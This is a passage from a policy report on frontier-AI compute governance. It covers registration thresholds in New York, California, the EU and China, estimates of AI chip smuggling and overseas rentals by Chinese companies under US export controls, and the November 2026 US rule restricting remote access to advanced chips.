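| China | Services able to influence or mobilise the public | Algorithm details and self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Filing number and a description |

China is further along than the American states in publishing official counts. The Cyberspace Administration announced that 302 generative AI services had completed its filing process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. One company may have several of these services. California must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's annual reports start a year later. A low number in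 either state's reports would be hard to interpret, because so few kinds of event are reportable.

### Should the class consist of models or companies?

Drafters disagree about whether to define the class by the model or by the company that makes it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* sets out the case for a compute threshold. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a high threshold exempts small developers, who cannot afford training runs that large. A compute threshold also complements rules for cloud providers, since a regulator could compare a developer's declaration with the provider's chip-hours. The Commerce Department set the threshold at 10^26 operations in the federal reporting rule it proposed in 2024.

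*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should instead cover large developers as companies. Much of what New York requires supports this view. Protection against theft, internal use of unreleased models and incident response all depend on how a company works, and a company usually has several models at once.

Changes in how developers improve their models also weaken the case for a compute test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that governments could roughly predict a new model's abilities from chips and energy while developers relied on growth in pretraining, the long first stage of training. But a developer can also improve results by giving a finished model more compute for each answer. New York's threshold counts the compute used for training and modification, so this extra compute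 would not bring a model into the class. A company-based test would still include a large developer that improved its models this way.

Company size is an imperfect measure of risk because revenue can come from businesses unrelated to AI development, such as advertising or telephones, and a company can build a dangerous model before earning anything from it. Spending on AI research would be a closer measure, but a regulator would have to define which salaries and chips count. Under any measure, a fixed threshold may lead some companies to stay just below it.

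New York's law combines the two approaches. Revenue determines which companies have the heavier duties, but those duties apply only to their frontier models. A large developer could train a smaller model on a bigger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and keep the smaller model below 10^26 operations. The Act's definition does not mention the compute used to produce those answers. The company would stay on the register because of its bigger model but would not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one, however capable it was.

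The national registers that McKernon and colleagues propose would list models. New York's list will name each developer once, however many frontier models it has. A register of models would show how many each developer has, but officials would need a rule for deciding when an update creates a new model. New York faces the same problem with transparency reports, which developers must publish for "substantially modified" models. It lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies as a substantial modification.

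Both American states have a way to reconsider the boundary. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, and DIGIT can recommend changes in its annual report, but the legislatures would still have to act on the advice.

### Three developers under the same tests

Three hypothetical companies all serve customers in New York and the EU. A large laboratory trains its own model with 5 × 10^26 operations. A start-up with wealthy investors trains one with 2 × 10^26, and a software company fine-tunes a model it obtained from the laboratory.

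| | Laboratory | Start-up | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Group revenue last year | $20 billion | $30 million | $2 billion |
| Frontier developer in New York? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Must register in New York? | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Must notify the European Commission? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

In New York, the laboratory has every duty. The start-up must publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it does not have to register, publish a safety framework or send quarterly summaries, even though its training run would have cost about $368 million at the prices used earlier. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, and DIGIT might learn of it only after a critical incident.

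If the product succeeded and revenue passed $500 million during 2028, the start-up would become a large developer only in January 2029. An investor's revenue would count toward the threshold only if the investor controlled the start-up, so a technology giant's minority stake would not make it qualify sooner. A class defined by spending on compute could have included the start-up while it was still training the model. The EU's threshold, which does not depend on revenue, would also include it.

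Whether the software company is a frontier developer depends on the reading of the Act. Training its fine-tuned model took more than 10^26 operations in total, because the count includes the laboratory's original run. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the software company itself used only 10^24 operations, so on that reading it is outside the class. A lawyer could reply that the definition refers back to the threshold for the model, which includes earlier training by anyone.

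The narrower reading seems more likely, since the broader one could make any business that lightly adapts a large enough model a frontier developer. Under the broader reading, this company's $2 billion in revenue would also make it a large developer, even if none of that revenue came from AI. It would have to register and publish a framework for managing the risks of a model that another company had trained. DIGIT can make rules under the Act and could try to clarify the point before such a case reaches a court.

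The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer. A company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The software company would need about 1.7 × 10^26 operations to reach that level, roughly 170 times what it used.

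## What happened after the United States restricted chip sales to Chinese companies?

New York's register is too new to show how companies respond to it. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, and these controls are the largest test so far of a compute rule aimed at one class of buyers. Chinese companies rented chips in other countries (displacement), and smugglers brought chips into China (evasion). The number of chips rented or smuggled is much less certain.

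### Four years of changing rules

After the first controls, Chinese companies could still buy two weaker Nvidia chips, the A800 and H800. Their computing performance was only 10% to 30% below that of the versions sold elsewhere, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

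In October 2023, the Commerce Department banned those chips too. It also barred sellers from exporting advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company therefore could not lawfully avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The rules changed several more times. In April 2025, the Department began to require a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Chinese buyers had already imported almost $18 billion of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025, the Trump administration approved sales of some advanced chips to customers in mainland China, according to Mondaq (2026). The controls were therefore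 much tighter in some months than in others, and anyone who measures their effect has to allow for this.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

The 2023 rule did not specify whether a Chinese company could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its work on chips the company could not buy. Older guidance suggested that it could. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that "providing computational capacity" fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), Heim and Egan told the Bureau that the controls did not prohibit such rentals. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies could rent capacity in Southeast Asia until the Bureau restricted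 the practice in November 2026.

The Bureau now says the 2023 wording already covered some of these arrangements, according to National Law Review. If a court agreed, some of the displacement that looked lawful would have been a violation all along.

Alibaba is the largest customer of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, according to Financial Times reporting cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. A201, a Malaysian data centre, is due to open in 2027 with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The New York Times expects it to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

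Neither report gives the amount of compute the Chinese customer rents, but Megaspeed's revenue allows a rough guess at the size of one supplier. It rose from zero in 2023 to $294 million in 2024, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. At the rental price of $2.65 an hour used earlier, $294 million would pay for about 111 million chip-hours, enough for one and a half training runs of 10^26 operations. However, that price is from 2026, and the revenue may include money from customers outside China.

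There is less evidence on AI chip imports than the debate suggests. National Law Review writes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly cited as top-ten importers of AI chips after the controls tightened, but it gives no quantities. The figures for Singapore measure its share of Nvidia's revenue, and Nvidia may record a sale in one country when the chips end up in another. Heim and Egan, writing in December 2023, put that share at 15% for the latest quarter, and Grunewald and Fist put it at 18% for 2024.

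The quarter in which Singapore's share was 15% was almost over when the Department announced the October 2023 rule, so most of that share must have an earlier cause, although Grunewald and Fist describe the 2024 figure as a sharp increase shortly after the rule. The 2022 controls may be part of the explanation. Nvidia's total revenue was also growing so fast that even a constant share would have meant many more chips.

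Grunewald and Fist also doubt that the region needed so many chips for itself. Only 300 AI companies started in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany and 388 in Japan. This is some evidence for their view, but a data centre does not need local start-ups, because it can rent its chips to customers anywhere.

### How many chips did smugglers bring into China?

Smuggling was probably small-scale before the October 2023 rule. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

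This figure comes from a model of two smuggling routes. The model divides each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold in a year, and gives every factor a plausible range based on press reports. It then combines the ranges into a spread of possible totals. Because the model extrapolates from known cases, the median is an estimate, not a count of traced chips.

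Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips on cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for cards. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips.

Some listings may be fake, and two sellers may advertise the same chips. On the other hand, a buyer who wants thousands of chips probably negotiates directly with a supplier and never appears on these sites.

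Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first adds up alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowers that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells. Together, the methods give a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

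Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases reached China and made up 25% of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. At 80%, the total would be about 190,000, and at 10%, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. It based its middle value of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

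The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of its estimates with those of Grunewald and Fist and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk. It counts chips of all kinds, without adjusting for their computing power.

| Estimate | Year | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
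| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The medians are close, but the estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from them.

Epoch AI's itemised total of 282,000 H100-equivalents also comes mostly from two cases. Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro and chips imported by Megaspeed make up 89% of it. Without Megaspeed, the total would be 171,000.

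### What courts have established

By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Only some of these cases have produced guilty pleas.

In October 2025, Haochun Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling* by realamericasvoice. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China, according to the plea agreement. That is about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

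The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China from about October 2023. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish that all $2.5 billion worth reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places $510 million worth there. The charges against the other two, including a Super Micro co-founder, remain allegations, and the company is not a defendant.

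In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Several other cases are still allegations. Prosecutors accuse the owner of a California computer company of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million in 2023 and 2024, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* in Tom's Hardware. The Department of Justice has charged three more people with planning shipments to China through Thailand.

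Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a case that includes the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it prosecutes offences under its own law. A conviction there would not necessarily show that the servers reached China.

### Megaspeed

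It can be hard to tell displacement from evasion. In October 2025, for example, the New York Times reported an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had either made about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Renting out the chips from a data centre in Malaysia appeared lawful at the time, but shipping them to China without a licence was illegal.

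Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not counted, or they might have left the country. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no evidence of diversion.

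The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed in June, after which the Department of Justice took over the criminal investigation. Separately, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in server purchases since February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

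On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, and it will normally refuse licences for exports to them. The Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the six, an Alibaba subsidiary, had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips, bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports.

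Megaspeed says it complies with the export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, although his trade ministry is still investigating. American authorities had not disclosed any charges against the company by 17 November, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia, which they are treating as a witness, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

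### Separating displacement from ordinary growth

Data centres in Southeast Asia would have bought more AI chips after 2022 even without the controls, because demand was growing across the world. Import totals don't show how much of the increase came from this growth and how much from Chinese demand displaced by the controls. Comparing Chinese and other customers of the same data centres could separate the two. The figures below are invented.

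| Compute rented in the region | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese customers | 20 | 120 |
| Other customers | 80 | 240 |
| Total | 100 | 360 |

Other customers tripled their use. If Chinese customers had done the same, they would have rented 60 units instead of 120, so the extra 60 are an estimate of displacement. An analyst who saw only the total might attribute the whole increase of 260 units to the controls, which is more than four times that estimate.

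The estimate assumes that Chinese demand would otherwise have grown at the same rate as other customers' demand, but Chinese developers might have expanded faster for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. Monthly data would help, because a jump in Chinese rentals just after October 2022 or October 2023, without a similar jump among other customers, would be hard to explain by ordinary growth.

Heim and Egan proposed collecting similar data in 2023. American cloud providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. These reports would have revealed a shift towards American providers, but not rentals from a Singaporean company such as Megaspeed.

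The brief H20 ban of 2025 coincided with a surge in smuggling of AI chips into China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth between April and July, and Epoch AI observes that demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the ban ended. But the chip that buyers wanted most in those months was Nvidia's new B200, which was far better than the H20, so some of the surge may have been due to its arrival.

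The November 2026 rule will be hard to evaluate for a similar reason. It restricts rentals by Chinese companies and requires licences for many chip exports to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A fall in those countries' chip imports could result from either change.

### Did Chinese companies end up with less compute?

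The controls may still have reduced Chinese companies' access to compute, since smuggling and rentals may have replaced only part of what they would otherwise have bought. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025. This implies that China had about 9% of the world's AI compute, or 6% without the smuggled chips.

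These percentages exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. If they had rented as much as smugglers brought in, their share would have been about 12%. The percentages also don't show how much China would have had without the controls, so the argument that the controls had an effect relies partly on evidence about the companies themselves.

Grunewald and Fist quote the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, who said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" for his company, not money. They estimate that in 2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best one a company could legally export to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Chinese companies preferred American hardware. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

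People who doubt that the restrictions held Chinese companies back usually point to DeepSeek, whose models matched strong Western ones on many tests. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained those models on H800 chips, which it could buy legally before October 2023. The models are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the tighter rule that followed.

Sources disagree about the prices of restricted chips in China, which could show how scarce the chips had become. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. If so, the controls barely raised the cost of compute for a company willing to buy on the black market. Epoch AI reports that resellers can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and lists one order in which about $50 million worth of hardware sold for $103 million. At those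 prices, a Chinese company would get half to two-thirds as much compute for its money.

The evidence suggests that Chinese companies' access to chips fell, although nobody has measured by how much. The form of access also changed. A company that switched from buying chips to renting them could still train a model, but its provider could cut it off partway through.

### What a ban can reveal about a register

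The amount of chip smuggling under the export controls is a poor guide to how many developers would avoid a rule that only required them to register. A Chinese developer that obeyed the controls lost access to the world's best hardware, which is a far stronger reason to move or hide than New York's filing duties.

Weak enforcement probably increased the evasion too. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a single officer covering Southeast Asia and Australasia, and about $55 million for all its export enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made more than that in profit from just three reported cases.

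The controls also produced little information about where chips ended up. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this gives chip companies an incentive to know as little as possible about the final owners of their products. They recommend that companies notify the Bureau of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, and that chip designers add a way to check a chip's location.

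This would amount to a register of chips alongside the ban. With it, officials could have checked Megaspeed's purchases against an inspection of its data centres much sooner. Smugglers would still have a reason to file false notifications, because the sales they wanted to hide would remain illegal.

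## How does the November 2026 US rule treat computing rented to Chinese companies?

After 2022, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips rented them abroad instead. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts large rentals of this kind outside the United States. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there can receive chips without a licence if their suppliers report the shipments every month.

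The rule is meant to keep companies in China and certain other countries from renting enough computing power to train and run models that could support military or intelligence work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about issuing it. Companies must comply while the Bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule is weeks old, so claims about its effects are still predictions.

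### When a rental needs a licence

The main provision applies to anyone who supplies advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

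A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22. The rule treats Hong Kong as part of China. As under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries are also covered.

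The rule also applies when another company does the work on a Chinese company's behalf. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it covers a customer from outside the embargoed countries that trains or helps to train a model for a Chinese company, or that provides models to a Chinese company. The last category could include many ordinary software businesses. For example, a Japanese developer that sells access to its models may have a few Chinese firms among thousands of clients, and its data centre operator would have to find out whether it does.

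The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre operator in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if the chips stay in the building and another company imported them.

The rule has one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. For these customers, it mostly replaces the licence with a report, in which the supplier must tell the Bureau who the customer is, how much TPP the customer can use and what checks the supplier made. But data centres usually cannot see what their customers run, so they would have to trust a customer who claimed to be ranking products and not training a chatbot. Katten also points out that the rule contradicts itself, because under its introduction data centres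 that serve recommender systems have only 90 days before they too need a licence.

### What 12 million TPP means

TPP measures the speed of a chip. National Law Review gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the number of bits in each number. A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the rate gives the number of operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second without the shortcut that skips zeros, so its TPP is

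989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but each number has half as many bits, so speed multiplied by bit length is the same. The choice of arithmetic therefore matters for New York's threshold but not for this one.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, and one H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer passes the threshold with its 758th H100. National Law Review calculated the equivalent for other hardware.

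| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 758 H100s running for a hundred days would perform

758 × 3.46 × 10^21 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

This is about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than 3% of New York's threshold of 10^26. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach New York's threshold. Renting them for the hundred days would cost about $4.8 million at $2.65 per chip per hour, and they would draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

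The rule will therefore affect many Chinese customers that are not close to training a frontier model, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud providers would have covered only a few developers.

A threshold based on capacity is easier to apply than one based on total operations, because a data centre operator knows how many chips it is about to rent out but can only guess how many operations the customer will perform. The disadvantage is that capacity does not account for how long the chips are rented. A customer that rented 700 H100s for four years would stay below the threshold, while one that rented 1,000 for a month would exceed it despite doing far less computing.

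### Adding up chips in different places

The rule counts a customer's chips in "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing them between such sites. Linked data centres are connected physically or digitally so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Japan from the same operator. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

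It is less clear whether an operator must add up the chips of unrelated Chinese customers. If three of them rent 300 H100s each, they have 14.2 million TPP in total, but each has less than half of the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule leaves this open. Katten advises operators to keep a total for each group of related customers, but that would not be enough if the Bureau counted all covered customers together.

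A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, none of which would see a rental above the threshold. To use all the chips for one training run, the customer would have to connect the sites, which might make them linked data centres. But to recognise this, each operator would have to know what the others were providing, and the rule does not set up an office to collect and compare their records.

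### What sellers must find out

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs. The rule also requires sellers to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. This ownership or control test is broader than asking where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau wants to catch Chinese companies that spin off a subsidiary or rearrange their ownership to leave the covered class.

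If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must either resolve the doubt before shipping anything or apply for a licence. Grunewald and Fist thought the earlier controls rewarded ignorance, but a seller may now lose a sale because of it.

This presumption is less useful when a data centre's customer information is false than when it is missing. A complete and plausible customer list raises no suspicion, even if one customer is secretly renting for a Chinese company. Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale to covered companies and allow audits, which would give the data centre a way to check for such arrangements.

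Companies will mostly keep the names they collect through these checks to themselves. Sellers must be able to show the Bureau their evidence, but they do not have to send it regular lists of who is renting chips. The Bureau will learn about Chinese customers mainly from licence applications, the filings on recommender systems and its own investigations, and it will learn little about rentals below the threshold.

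### The February deadline

A data centre operator that was already renting a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that a pending application will not be enough.

The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks it may be reasonable to assume that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP. An operator below that level could still worry that the Bureau meant a lower number.

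It is also unclear which law an operator would break if it missed the deadline. The main provision requires a licence to export or transfer chips, and an operator whose chips and customers have stayed the same has arguably transferred nothing since the rule began. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which would presumably make it harder to buy more American chips. This would matter a lot to an operator planning to expand, but less to one that already had the hardware it needed.

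### Licences for some buyers, reports for others

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. For example, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a Malaysian company that will use them to serve Malaysian banks. According to National Law Review (2026), the Bureau will consider national security, the quality of the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

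The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier must file a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the companies involved, their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

American companies are exempt only from the location-based licence, so the main provision still applies if an American operator in Malaysia rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. The table shows how the two requirements combine in some invented cases.

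| Data centre | Customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian banks | No, monthly report | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese developer with 1,000 H100s | No, monthly report | Yes |
| German company in Germany | Chinese developer with 500 H100s | No | No |
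| German company in Germany | Chinese developer with 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Any company in Virginia | Chinese developer with 10,000 H100s | No | No |

In the first two rows, the data centres do the same work in the same country, but the US government can refuse chips to the local company and only observes shipments to the American one. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian operator might respond by selling its business to an American company or letting one own the chips. Licensed shipments would then fall and reported shipments would rise, without any change in Malaysia's computing power.

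The Bureau could see this because it receives both the licence applications and the monthly reports. But its figures start only when the rule does, and they describe shipments. A monthly report might show that an American company received 10,000 B300s, which have 45 times the threshold TPP, but it would probably show little about who later rented them.

The monthly reports may also lead to stricter rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by President Trump about possible restrictions on data centres that American companies operate abroad, though it is unclear whether these restrictions will become policy. The government would learn from the reports which companies they would affect.

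### The rule it replaced

In the November rule, the Bureau also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for some groups of countries, and would have controlled exports of the weights of advanced models. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

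The AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, but it limits how many chips a Chinese company can use at once rather than how many a buyer can receive in a year.

A worldwide requirement would have been harder to avoid by choosing another country, but nobody enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so there is no evidence on whether such a requirement would have caused less displacement. Under the new rule, a German data centre with ordinary customers can import American chips without a licence or a monthly report, and Katten expects projects in Europe to continue on that basis.

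### Where Chinese demand could move

The most obvious gap is computing rented inside the United States. The rule covers exports, and a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country, so, as National Law Review points out, it does not restrict what a Chinese company can rent there. American providers also have no duty to report such rentals, because the Commerce Department never finalized its 2024 proposal to make them identify foreign customers.

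If Chinese demand moved to American data centres, the US government could order the providers directly to hand over records. This might be better for security than rentals in Malaysia. But the purpose of the rule is to reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, and the move would not do that.

Some Chinese customers may keep their rentals below the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several data centres consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. This would make compliance easier, but could also keep the chips at each site below 12 million TPP. Dividing the chips this way would make them less useful for a large training run, but might matter little for running finished models.

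Others may buy chips for use in China. Under terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026, American companies can get licences to sell some chips there, but their shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what they supply to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own remote users. This alternative is limited because the licences exclude the best chips, which are the ones Chinese companies went abroad to rent.

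A Chinese company could also design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them. The rule tightens the checks that factories must make on such orders, and the change affects other countries too. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that makes orders easier, so they face immediate disruption unless the Bureau has already approved them.

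Smuggling might also increase. National Law Review says companies had little reason to divert chips to China while they could apparently provide the same computing power legally from a neighbouring country. Large rentals now need a licence, which makes the legal option less attractive. But renting was never a complete substitute for smuggling, since smugglers were already bringing in large numbers of chips when renting seemed lawful.

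### Does the Bureau have the authority?

The Bureau's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these, as the Bureau said in earlier guidance. WilmerHale adds that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over cloud access. Congress has not passed it. An opponent could argue that the Bureau's support for the bill implies it lacked that authority.

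The Bureau answers that it still controls the chips. It already restricts what buyers may do with exported goods, and it calls the new provision "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument seems strongest when an American company is about to ship a chip to a data centre with Chinese customers. It is weaker when a Malaysian operator already owns the chip and only signs a new contract. A court could in principle uphold the duties on sellers and strike down those on operators.

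Two law firms also question the Bureau's account of its earlier rules. The Bureau says its October 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney writes that the older rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

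The 50% test and the new threshold of 12 million TPP cover different data centres. A Chinese company that rents 400 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre meets the 50% test but stays below the threshold. A company that rents 4,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large one rents more than five times the threshold but does not meet the 50% test.

The Bureau encourages companies that may have broken the older rule to report themselves. These disclosures could provide the first official information on how much computing power Chinese companies rented before November 2026. They would almost certainly be incomplete, because disclosing a rental would mean admitting a possible violation of a rule that many lawyers did not think applied. Katten advises clients to speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

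### What Nvidia and Malaysia have done

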